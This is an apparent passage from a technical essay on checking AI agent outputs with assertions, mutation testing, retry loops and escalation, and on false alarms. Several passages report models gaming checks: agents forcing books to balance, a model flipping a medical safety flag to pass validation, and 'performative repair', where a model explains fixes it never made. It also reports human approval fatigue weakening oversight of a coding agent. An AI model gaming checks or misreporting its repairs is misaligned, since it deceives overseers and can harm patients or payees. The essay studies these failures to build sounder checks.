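The first assertion turns one invoice's tax rate into a general rule. The third is always true, because an absolute difference is never below 0, so it doesn't test the arithmetic it appears to check. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) gives the simplest assertion of this kind, the single word "true", which every program satisfies.

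An assertion therefore needs two scores:

coverage = wrong outputs rejected / all wrong outputs

false-alarm rate = correct outputs rejected / all correct outputs

An assertion that is always true scores 0% on both, and one that is always false scores 100% on both.

Some false alarms come from a missing precondition. The assertion "total is above 0" is right for invoices but fails on a credit note, whose total is negative. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) makes the same point about ordinary programs, where a tool helps programmers find bugs only if every failure it reports comes from a valid input.

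### How well programmers do

People also write bad assertions. In *The use of self checks and voting in software error detection* (Leveson, Cha and colleagues, 1990), 24 programmers worked separately to write checks for an aerospace program. They first wrote checks using only the requirements, then added checks to an existing version of the program. The researchers ran the resulting programs to see which errors the checks detected.

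The programmers' checks varied greatly in effectiveness. Some missed an error only because they were in the wrong place, and many raised false alarms. Checks based on the requirements did worse alone than when combined with checks based on the code. Still, the checks revealed faults that had escaped a comparison of 28 versions of the program on a million random inputs, because they could examine intermediate values as well as final answers.

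### Assertions from prompt edits

When a model's output is wrong, programmers often add an instruction to the prompt. Each addition describes a failure that somebody has seen or expects. Shankar, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SPADE*, built a program that turns these edits into assertions:

1. It compares each version of a prompt with the previous one and finds, for example, the new sentence "Keep the note under 100 words."
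2. GPT-4 turns the change into a criterion, here a word limit.
3. GPT-4 writes one or more Python functions to test the criterion. If code can't decide, the function asks a model a yes-or-no question.
4. The program runs every function on about 75 outputs that people have labeled good or bad.
5. It selects the smallest set of functions with a coverage of at least 60% and a false-alarm rate of at most 25%.

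The last step has to consider the whole set, because an output fails if any assertion rejects it. If three assertions each reject a different 10% of the good outputs, together they reject 30%. GPT-4 wrote 106 assertions for a program that suggests outfits. Sixty-seven met the 25% limit individually, but together they rejected 88% of the good outputs.

The smallest set has the opposite weakness, since it ignores any failure that is missing from the labeled outputs. For a program that writes welcome emails, one assertion caught every bad output in the sample, so SPADE dropped the other 23. A second version of SPADE therefore tries to keep an assertion if it might catch something that the others would miss. It minimizes

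(assertions selected) + (assertions left out that the selected ones do not make redundant)

under the same two limits. GPT-4 decides which assertions make others redundant, and an average of 82% of the redundancies it reported were real. These are the results for nine pipelines, with the two rates averaged across them:

| Selection rule | Assertions kept | Coverage | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
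| Every assertion that meets the limit individually | 235 | Almost 100% | 32% |
| Smallest set | 18 | 75% | 12% |
| Second version | 168 | 93% | 10% |

The program selected and scored the assertions on the same labeled outputs, so both rates would probably be worse on new outputs. Some assertions also failed to test the intended criterion. In an early release, GPT-4 implemented the criterion "avoid unrelated ideas" by searching the reply for phrases such as "unrelated".

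*PROMPTEVALS* (Vir, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) pairs 2,087 prompts that programmers had published with 12,623 criteria, about six per prompt. GPT-4o wrote the criteria in three passes, first drafting a list, then adding what it had missed, and finally removing criteria that were wrong, redundant or hard to test. Human reviewers found that the first drafts had missed an average of 1.35 criteria per prompt. In the final lists, the reviewers added an average of fewer than 0.02 criteria per list and removed fewer than 0.2.

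The researchers scored other models on how closely their criteria matched the finished lists in meaning. GPT-4o scored 68% when it wrote a list in one pass. Two much smaller models, trained on some of the finished lists, both scored 82%. This shows that a small model can learn to imitate the three-pass process. Nobody turned the criteria into assertions and ran them on outputs, so the results don't show whether they catch errors.

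### Criteria that change as people grade

EvalGen, the program in *Who Validates the Validators?*, gives people a larger part in the process. A model suggests criteria, which the user can edit, and then writes several candidate assertions for each. Meanwhile, the user grades some outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen selects the assertion that best matches the grades. Its measure of alignment combines coverage *c* and false-alarm rate *f*:

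alignment = 2*c*(1 − *f*) / (*c* + 1 − *f*)

Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE on two tasks. For product descriptions, EvalGen's four assertions caught 73% of the bad outputs, while SPADE's nine caught 49%. Both sets rejected 39% of the good outputs, so EvalGen's alignment was 2 × 0.73 × 0.61 / (0.73 + 0.61), or about 66%. For notes on medical calls, both sets caught 33% of the bad outputs and rejected 10% of the good ones, but EvalGen used three assertions and SPADE used five. The researchers had chosen EvalGen's criteria and also graded the outputs, which may have favored EvalGen.

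Shankar and colleagues then watched nine professionals use EvalGen to check a program that extracted names from tweets. Most were happy with the suggested criteria, but while grading, the participants discovered rules that were not in the prompt, kept revising their criteria and sometimes changed earlier grades. The researchers call this "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out some of those criteria by grading. The participants gave an average of 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 7 when asked whether the final assertions matched their grades.

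Similarly, a clerk grading invoice records may accept several with an estimated due date before seeing one marked "payable on receipt" and deciding that the field should have been empty. The clerk then has to regrade the earlier records, or the program will select assertions that match the old rule.

### Assertions from past runs

Daikon, a tool that predates language models, infers "likely invariants" from the values a program produces. It starts with a fixed list of patterns, such as "*x* is above a constant" and "*x* + *y* = *z*", and applies them to the program's variables to form candidate rules. It discards any rule that a recorded run breaks, and reports a surviving rule only if it is unlikely to have held by chance.

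Suppose the harness has recorded three correct invoices:

| Net | Tax | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200.00 | 240.00 | 1,440.00 |
| 500.00 | 100.00 | 600.00 |
| 80.00 | 16.00 | 96.00 |

The three invoices fit the rule that net plus tax equals the total, but they also fit the rule that tax is 20% of net. A fourth invoice taxed at 5% would eliminate the second rule. If the company buys nothing at that rate until next year, the rule will remain in place until then and reject the first such invoice.

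*Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi, 2026) notes two more limits. This approach can find only rules that fit its patterns, and it can learn a bug as a rule if the recorded runs contain one. The learned checks on tool results described earlier have similar limits.

### Contracts from documents and traces

In *Contract2Tool*, Babu and Iyer (2026) had models write contracts for tools, using each tool's schema, its documentation and traces of past calls. Each contract lists the facts a tool needs, the facts it produces and how risky it is. A program then translates the facts into a fixed vocabulary, deletes duplicates and rejects contracts with unknown facts or invalid risk levels. The harness uses the contracts to show the agent only the tool it needs next.

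Traces supplied information missing from the documentation. The documentation described a calendar search as returning a list of events. The next tool needed an event's identifier, and the traces showed that this identifier became available after a search. The harness offered the correct next tool in 84.1% of 283 steps when Claude Opus 4.8 wrote contracts from documentation, and in every step when it wrote them with traces.

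Agents completed 98.0% of tasks with the best learned contracts, compared with 99.0% with handwritten ones and 77.5% when they saw all 100 tools. Only 77% of the learned contracts matched the handwritten ones exactly, but many of the differences were harmless. However, the tools were invented, and the traces came mainly from correct solutions to the benchmark's own tasks. Real logs would contain failed calls and leave out rare uses of a tool.

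### Injecting errors on purpose

A programmer who wants to measure coverage needs wrong outputs, and there may be few real ones. Mutation testing creates them. The programmer makes copies of something correct, puts one small error into each copy, and counts how many of these "mutants" the assertions reject. Here are eight mutants of the invoice record and three assertions:

| Injected error | Total is above 0 | Net + tax = total | Total matches the order |
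|---|---|---|---|
| Total of 1,404.00 | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Total of −1,440.00 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Net of 1,020.00 | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Tax of 204.00 | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| All amounts ten times too large | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| USD instead of EUR | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| First line in place of the second | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Another supplier's order for the same amount | Missed | Missed | Missed |
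| Errors caught | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Together, the assertions catch five of the eight errors. The first assertion adds nothing, because the other two catch the only error it finds. The three missed errors suggest that the next assertion should compare the currency, quantities and supplier with the approved order. An assertion that is always true would catch none of the eight, so this test would expose it.

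The programmer also has to run the assertions on correct invoices. If they reject 2 out of 50, the false-alarm rate is 4%.

The result depends on the choice of mutants. Endres and colleagues tested assertions on faulty programs, some written by a model asked for a correct program and others by a model told to include an error. In one test with GPT-4, assertions caught 52% of all the faulty programs but only 40% of those with unintended errors. Invoices that an agent has actually misread are therefore valuable test cases.

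Mutation testing shows that an assertion would reject a wrong record if the harness ran it. To test whether the harness runs the assertion and acts on the result, a programmer can sabotage a test copy of the system. For example, they can replace the payment tool with one that returns a success code but stores nothing, then see whether the run stops and an alert reaches a person. This kind of test found the 67 checks in Wu's study that had never run their own code.

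### Postconditions from ordinary language

Endres and colleagues used mutants to test how well models turn a description of a program into a postcondition, a task they call "nl2postcond". GPT-4 wrote assertions for 164 short Python problems, and the researchers counted an assertion as correct if it held in every test of a correct program.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Correct assertions | Mutants that the correct assertions caught |
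|---|---|---|
| Describe the program's whole behavior | 63% | 85% |
| Describe one aspect of it | 77% | 52% |

The simpler assertions were correct more often but caught fewer errors. In a sample of 900, nearly half included a test of the result's type, and these caught an average of 27% of the mutants. Only 17.5% required a number to equal a calculated value, but these caught 89%. In a separate test on large Java projects, the models' postconditions caught 64 real historical bugs.

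Zhang and Zhai (2026), in *POSTCONDBENCH*, repeated the exercise with newer models and 420 harder functions from 121 real projects. They called a set of postconditions complete if it was correct and caught every mutant (about 24 per function).

| Model | Correct | Complete | Correct in at least one of five attempts | Complete in at least one of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 20.7% | 82.2% | 29.2% |
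| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 25.5% | 80.2% | 44.6% |

Completeness is a strict standard, because a set that misses one mutant fails, and both models are more than a year old. But the gap remained when the researchers gave the models a short guide to the notation. Claude's share of correct sets rose to 81.4%, while its share of complete sets rose only to 28.3%. *SpecMind* (2026), which lets a model revise its postconditions over several turns, found that more attempts produced more correct postconditions and caught more bugs.

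Zhang and Zhai examined 50 incorrect postconditions. In 54%, the model had misused the notation or its functions, which often causes a visible error message. In another 34%, the postcondition required behavior that neither the code nor the description supported. The researchers also examined 50 cases in which correct postconditions missed a mutant. In 78% of these, the postconditions said too little about the function's result, for example by testing only its type or, like "total is above 0", only a broad range.

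### When the model and its check share a misreading

If a model misunderstands a task, it may write an assertion with the same misunderstanding. Endres and colleagues give the example of a function that removes duplicates from a list. The programmer wants to remove every number that appears more than once, so that [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] becomes [1, 3, 4]. But the description could also mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4]. A model that reads it the second way could write the wrong function and an assertion that the function satisfies. Mutation testing wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the programmer would be making mutants of a function that was already wrong.

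One remedy is to have the assertion written in a separate context, without access to the answer or the code it will check, as Weng and colleagues did for their expected contracts. This prevents the model from copying a mistake out of the code. On simple problems, withholding the code may do little harm to correctness, since Endres and colleagues found no significant difference in correctness between assertions written with and without seeing a correct program. On the real projects in POSTCONDBENCH, however, the gap between correct and complete postconditions was largest when models saw only the description. A separate context also doesn't help if the description is ambiguous, since the same model may misread it twice.

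Using a different model reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program, and the versions failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Other researchers disputed the finding because their own experiments had given different results.

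Models from different companies can also share a misreading. Prasetya and colleagues gave 24 models 40 tasks, one of which was to write a postcondition for a program that finds the longest "stutter", a run of the same letter. Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 both wrote postconditions that passed 93% of the tests but failed the same kind of test, because they counted repeated digits such as "11" as stutters. The researchers add that a human programmer might miss this too.

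Executable tests caught that mistake because they came with known answers. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) shows that a formal proof is not enough, because code can satisfy its postcondition while both differ from what the user wanted. In different attempts at one program, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a postcondition that was too weak, one that was too strong and one that was correct. A verifier confirmed that the code satisfied all three, and only the tests revealed which were wrong.

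Tests of model-written assertions have to be thorough. Prasetya and colleagues first used handwritten tests that exercised every branch of each program, then added automatically generated ones. Of the postconditions by Claude 3.7 that had passed the handwritten tests, the generated tests showed that 32 (9.6%) were wrong. The generated tests could catch these errors because their expected answers came from a correct postcondition that a person had written for each task. If a model had supplied the answers, it could have misread the task and made the tests wrong too.

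Of these remedies, only human review can settle what an ambiguous request means, but reviewers tend to check the outputs an assertion rejected rather than look for errors it missed. When the nine EvalGen users inspected the results on outputs they had not graded, eight looked mainly at rejected outputs, and only one went through the outputs one by one to look for missed errors. Reviewing only rejected outputs would not expose an assertion that accepts everything.

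A reviewer therefore needs to see examples of what an assertion accepts. For the list function, seeing [1, 2, 3, 4] beside the original list would show the programmer at once that the model had misunderstood. For the invoice, the harness could show a clerk the three mutated invoices that every assertion accepted, and the clerk could judge whether the company would want to pay them.

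## False alarms, retries and disabled checks

A check that rejects one correct output in a hundred seems harmless, but an agent's run may have to pass fifty of them. If the false alarms are independent, the chance that a correct run passes all fifty is

0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605

so the checks stop 39.5% of the runs in which nothing is wrong. To keep that share below 5%, each check would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. The result depends on how much the checks overlap. If all fifty fail on the same unusual invoices, they stop only 1% of correct runs, and if no two ever fail on the same run, they stop 50%. Exact checks add nothing to the total while their assumptions hold.

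### Most alarms can be false

Suppose 2% of an agent's outputs are wrong, and a check catches 80% of the wrong ones but also rejects 5% of the correct ones. Out of 10,000 outputs, 200 are wrong and the check catches 160 of them. It also rejects 490 of the 9,800 correct outputs, so only 160 of its 650 alarms, or about 25%, are real.

Catching more errors would barely raise the share of alarms that are correct. Even if the check caught all 200 errors, only 29% of its alarms would be correct, whereas halving the false-alarm rate would raise the share to 40%. The share also falls as agents improve. If only 0.5% of outputs were wrong, about 7% of the original check's alarms would be correct, not much better than the baggage gate's 2 out of 42.

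### What a retry does to silent errors

Many harnesses respond to a failed check by asking the model again. Suppose that each time a model reads an invoice, the record it produces is correct with probability 0.70, wrong in a way the checks detect with probability 0.20, and wrong in a way they miss with probability 0.10. The harness retries until a record passes.

The first attempt produces an undetected error with probability 0.10. The second attempt happens only if the first failed a check, so it adds 0.20 × 0.10, the third adds 0.20² × 0.10, and so on. The total is

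0.10 × (1 + 0.20 + 0.20² + ...) = 0.10 / (1 − 0.20) = 0.125

Here is the result for 100 invoices:

| What the harness does | Correct | Silently wrong | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks nothing | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Stops at a failed check | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| Retries until a record passes | 87.5 | 12.5 | 0 |

Retrying leaves fewer errors than having no checks, but more silent errors than stopping. Of the 20 invoices that would have been stopped, 17.5 end up correct and 2.5 silently wrong. In both of the last two rows, 12.5% of accepted records are wrong, so an accepted record is no more reliable with retrying than with stopping. If the checks also raise false alarms on 5% of correct records, that share rises to 13.1%, because the harness discards those records and tries again.

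Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that resampling can't raise accuracy beyond a ceiling, however much computing power is available, because it can't lower the probability that a check accepts a wrong answer. They tested this on programming problems whose unit tests cover only part of the required behavior. When they penalized accepting a wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

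### When attempts are not independent

The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same probabilities, whatever happened before, but some invoices are harder to read than others. Suppose the model always reads 60 of the 100 invoices correctly. The other 40 are poor scans, and each attempt at one is correct with probability 0.25, detectably wrong with probability 0.50 and undetectably wrong with probability 0.25. The averages over all 100 invoices on the first attempt are still 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. But the harness retries only the poor scans, where half of the records that pass are wrong, so 20 invoices end up silently wrong instead of 12.5.

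Some evidence supports this pattern. Stroebl and colleagues found that tests accepted more wrong programs from models with lower accuracy on a single attempt. In mathematics, *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic grading with grading by hand. Automatic grading accepted more bad solutions on harder problems, and drawing more samples did not close the gap.

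*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026) tracked individual repairs to programs that agents wrote to retrieve figures from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office. In one setting, 20 of 90 runs needed a repair. All 20 programs ran afterwards, but only 14 gave exactly the right figures, and the other six (30%) were silently wrong. Of the 70 runs that needed no repair, 15 (21%) gave wrong answers. The difference fits the example of the poor scans, but 20 repairs are too few to establish it.

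### When the model sees the error message

A harness usually sends the model an error message explaining why its output failed. This can help the model find its mistake, but it also reveals what will pass. If these messages led a model to get 10 of the 20 rejected invoices past the checks without correcting them, silent errors would rise from 10 to at least 20. Agents have already done similar things, such as forcing books to balance and repeating queries until one passed.

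Some checks make it especially easy for a model to pass a retry without fixing the underlying error. The schema in *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability* (2026) accepts only the value "true" for safety flags in a medical record. If a model writes "false", the harness returns the field and the constraint it violated, and prompts the model for a correction that preserves clinical accuracy. The model can pass by changing the flag to "true", and the validator can't check whether the clinical facts support the change.

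A model may also describe a repair that it has not made. *ReadingMachine* (2026) presents a method for sorting the findings of many documents into themes. When some themes failed a test, the model kept returning them unchanged despite explicit instructions to revise them. When it also had to explain its repairs, it could give a suitable explanation without making the change, which the paper calls "performative repair". As a first remedy, the researchers had one model call write a repair plan and a second carry it out without seeing the earlier explanations.

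How much an error message should reveal depends on who controls the value. A gate can safely report that the approved amount is empty, because the agent can't fill it in. But the agent writes the invoice record itself, so "read the total on the page again" is a safer message than "the total should be 1,440.00".

### DSPy Assertions and their replacements

DSPy, an open-source library for programs that call language models, introduced two commands in 2023 that combine an assertion with a retry. Both take a condition and a message. If the condition is false, DSPy goes back to the model call that produced the output and repeats it, adding the rejected output and the message to the prompt. This is called backtracking, and by default it happens at most twice. After that, the two commands differ:

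- "Assert" is a hard constraint. It raises an error and stops the pipeline.
- "Suggest" is a soft constraint. It logs the failure and lets the pipeline continue.

In the documentation's example, a model has to find an actress who appeared in a certain short film and once played Ophelia. Its search query is too long, so it gets the message "Query should be short and less than 100 characters" and shortens the query to a few keywords. The check doesn't test whether the shorter query finds the right person.

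In tests on four text-generation tasks, the commands made outputs satisfy the constraints up to 164% more often and produced up to 37% more high-quality responses. These are the largest gains, so typical gains were smaller. The larger figure measures how often outputs satisfied the constraints, which the retries are directly meant to improve.

DSPy's *Roadmap Sketch* (2024) still listed assertions among the library's four core concepts. Version 2.6 replaced them with two modules, BestOfN and Refine, described in DSPy's *Output Refinement*. The programmer now sets a threshold and writes a function that scores each output. BestOfN runs the model up to N times and returns the first output that reaches the threshold. Refine also has a model write hints for the next attempt, using the previous output and the scoring function's code.

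The developers gave little explanation for the change. The DSPy 2.6.0 release notes contain the entry "Simplify built-in modules. Prepare for assertions v2." This suggests they wanted a simpler mechanism and had not given up on assertions. The old commands rewrote a program's prompts while it ran, whereas BestOfN only calls the same module again.

When every attempt fails, the replacement module BestOfN returns the output with the highest score, even if that score is below the threshold. This is reasonable for a summary that should have about 75 words, but it also means that an invoice record with inconsistent amounts comes back as an ordinary result. A programmer who wants a hard stop, as with "Assert", has to test the record again. Refine gives the model the exact code of the check that its output must satisfy.

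### What repair loops leave unrepaired

Verma's study of structured output shows that a retry can fail because the error message describes the wrong problem. Each run had three steps, and the harness checked each step's output with Pydantic, a Python library for validating data. When a check failed, the harness returned the error to the model and allowed up to three more attempts. Of 973 runs, 948 finished.

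Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for 24 of the 25 unfinished runs. On the first attempt at every step, it wrapped its output in code-block markers. The validator couldn't parse them, so all 475 first attempts failed with a syntax error. Roughly half of the second attempts passed, and the markers were gone by the third.

In the 24 unfinished runs, however, one text field had also been too long since the first attempt. The validator could not report this until the model removed the markers. After the first message about length, 23 of these runs had only one attempt left, and the other had two. Across all models, 354 of the 1,101 retry messages (32.2%) named only a syntax error when the output also broke another rule. Verma suggests that the harness remove the markers itself and report whatever errors remain, but did not test whether this reduces retries.

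Claude Haiku 4.5 also retried often, averaging 9.36 attempts per finished run when three would have been enough without errors. The 948 finished runs may still contain wrong answers that fit the schema.

Some failures came from limits that were slightly too low. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 28 of 178 attempts, 18 of them because the text was too long. One field had a limit of 250 characters, and the rejected texts were 251 to 315 characters long. When Verma applied higher limits to the same outputs, all 18 passed. If nothing downstream depends on the limit, these were false alarms, and a programmer could have avoided them by measuring typical lengths before setting the limits.

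A harness can avoid pointless repairs by first working out what kind of failure it has. *Scaffold, Fill, Verify* (2026) describes a program that builds data connections between business systems and sorts every validator message into four groups:

| Kind of failure | Response |
|---|---|
| The validator or a service behind it broke down | Repeat the call |
| The validator reported a known spurious error | Leave the output unchanged |
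| The test environment lacks something | Do not count it against the model |
| Anything else | Return the error to the step that caused it |

Only the last group leads to a repair. The program allows at most five rounds and stops earlier if the set of errors no longer shrinks. It then runs the result. If a test fails, it keeps a repair only if the test passes afterwards. Otherwise it restores the previous version, so a failed repair can't leave new damage.

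### Checks that programmers switch off

Programmers have long removed checks from finished software to make it faster. Hoare (1973), in *Hints on Programming Language Design*, called it absurd to check carefully during debugging, when nobody relies on the results, and then remove the checks when an error could be disastrous. He compared this to a sailor who wears a life jacket while training on land and takes it off at sea. He also warned that the debugging and final versions may behave differently, especially if the program contains a subtle mistake.

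In *Assertions*, Hoare recalled Algol customers who told him they did not want even the option of removing a certain run-time check. They knew how often it failed in live use.

Many languages let programmers turn assertions off. Python ignores every "assert" statement if someone starts it with -O. In C, defining NDEBUG removes assertions when the program is compiled, and Java leaves them off unless someone turns them on. If a harness uses a Python "assert" to confirm that a manager has approved a payment, adding -O to the start command removes that check without an error. An "if" statement that raises an exception would still run. Speed is rarely a reason to remove such a check from an agent, since comparing two numbers takes far less time than a model call.

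### Alarm fatigue

Too many alarms can disable a check in practice, even if its code still runs. Hospitals have studied this closely. In adult intensive care, devices raise about 820 alarms per patient each day, according to *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* reports that fewer than 23% of intensive-care alarms require action, close to the 25% in the example above. Alarms that require no action can make staff respond late, inadequately or not at all, and *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* adds that caregivers sometimes silence or disable the devices.

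*AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* compared nurses' scores on an alarm fatigue scale. The average score was 27.6 where fewer than 30% of alarms needed no action, and 35.4 where more than 70% needed no action. The survey was taken at one point in time, so it can't show that the alarms caused the fatigue.

People who supervise agents face a similar stream of permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users of its coding agent stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users can also turn off all permission prompts, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the prompts. This rate doesn't by itself show that users are inattentive, because most of the commands are probably safe.

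A test with dangerous commands is better evidence. According to the software blog Hyrax, people in Anthropic's test stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. Outside the test, users rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans but only 3% of its individual prompts. People may therefore read a few important questions carefully even if they click through many small ones.

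### Ariane 5

Fail-fast design assumes that stopping is safe. On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence because two computers had stopped as designed. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reconstructs what happened:

1. A unit that measured the rocket's position and movement tried to convert a number related to horizontal velocity into a smaller format. The number was too large, which raised an exception.
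2. The specification required the unit to report any exception, save the details and shut down its processor.
3. The backup unit ran the same software and had stopped for the same reason 0.05 seconds earlier.
4. The main computer received diagnostic data from the active unit and treated it as flight data.
5. It swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the forces on the rocket tore it apart.

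The calculation that failed served no purpose after lift-off. Engineers had carried it over from Ariane 4, whose horizontal velocity built up more slowly and never reached the limit. They had found seven variables that could cause this kind of exception but protected only four, partly to keep the processor's workload below 80%. Nobody tested the unit with Ariane 5's trajectory, though such a test would have revealed the problem.

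The Board concluded that the decision to shut down the processor, not the exception alone, caused the flight to fail. The designers had planned for random hardware faults, where a second unit usually still works. A software fault affects both units, just as two copies of a model can misread an input in the same way. The Board recommended that sensors never stop sending their best available data.

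The Ariane 5 unit could have abandoned the useless calculation and continued with the rest, as Shore's batch program abandons one transaction, so the failure does not show that the unit should have ignored the exception. The main computer also should not have accepted diagnostic data as measurements, the same mistake that turned an error message into a news report about Hugging Face. But a rocket in flight has no safe state in which to wait for repairs, whereas an invoice can safely stay unpaid until someone fixes the fault.

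### Choosing a response to a failed check

Let *p* be the chance that a failed check has caught a real error. As before, *H* is the harm from a wrong action and *B* is the loss from blocking a correct one. Logging the alarm and continuing has an expected loss of *pH*, and blocking the action has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*B*. The harness can also escalate the decision to a person, who catches a share *q* of the errors and whose time is worth *R*. If the person never rejects a correct action, escalating has an expected loss of *R* + *p*(1 − *q*)*H*.

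The table applies this to two actions, with invented costs in euros. A quarter of the alarms are real, a review costs €5, and the reviewer catches 95% of errors.

| | Paying an invoice | Choosing an expense category |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from a wrong action | 1,440.00 | 4.00 |
| Cost of a needless stop | 100.00 | 5.00 |
| Expected cost: log and continue | 360.00 | 1.00 |
| Expected cost: block | 75.00 | 3.75 |
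| Expected cost: escalate | 23.00 | 5.05 |

Logging and continuing is the worst choice for the payment, even though three out of four alarms are false, but it is the best choice for the expense category. Escalation depends on an attentive reviewer. If the reviewer caught only 80% of the wrong payments, escalating would cost 77.00, slightly more than blocking. Sending every doubtful expense category to the same reviewer could reduce their attention and make the payments less safe.

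Warning the agent has little downside, but it helps only if the agent can act on the warning, for example by consulting a second exchange-rate service. A retry suits a temporary fault or a page that the model can read again. If an action may already have taken effect, the harness has to check the current state before repeating the action. Every retry needs a limit and a fallback for when that limit is reached. Claude Code, for instance, returns to manual approval after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

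The same costs help decide whether a check should be fail-open or fail-closed. If a check crashes for reasons unrelated to the payment, the chance that the payment is wrong is still the usual 2%. Letting the payment through (fail-open) then costs 28.80 euros on average, and blocking it (fail-closed) costs 98.00. Fail-closed becomes cheaper for payments above 4,900 euros, or if more than about 6.5% of crashes coincide with a wrong payment. The second condition is plausible, because a check may crash because the agent supplied an order number that doesn't exist. Holding the payment for a person to review costs only 6.44 euros, as long as the harness reports the crash and the person knows that nobody has checked the payment yet.
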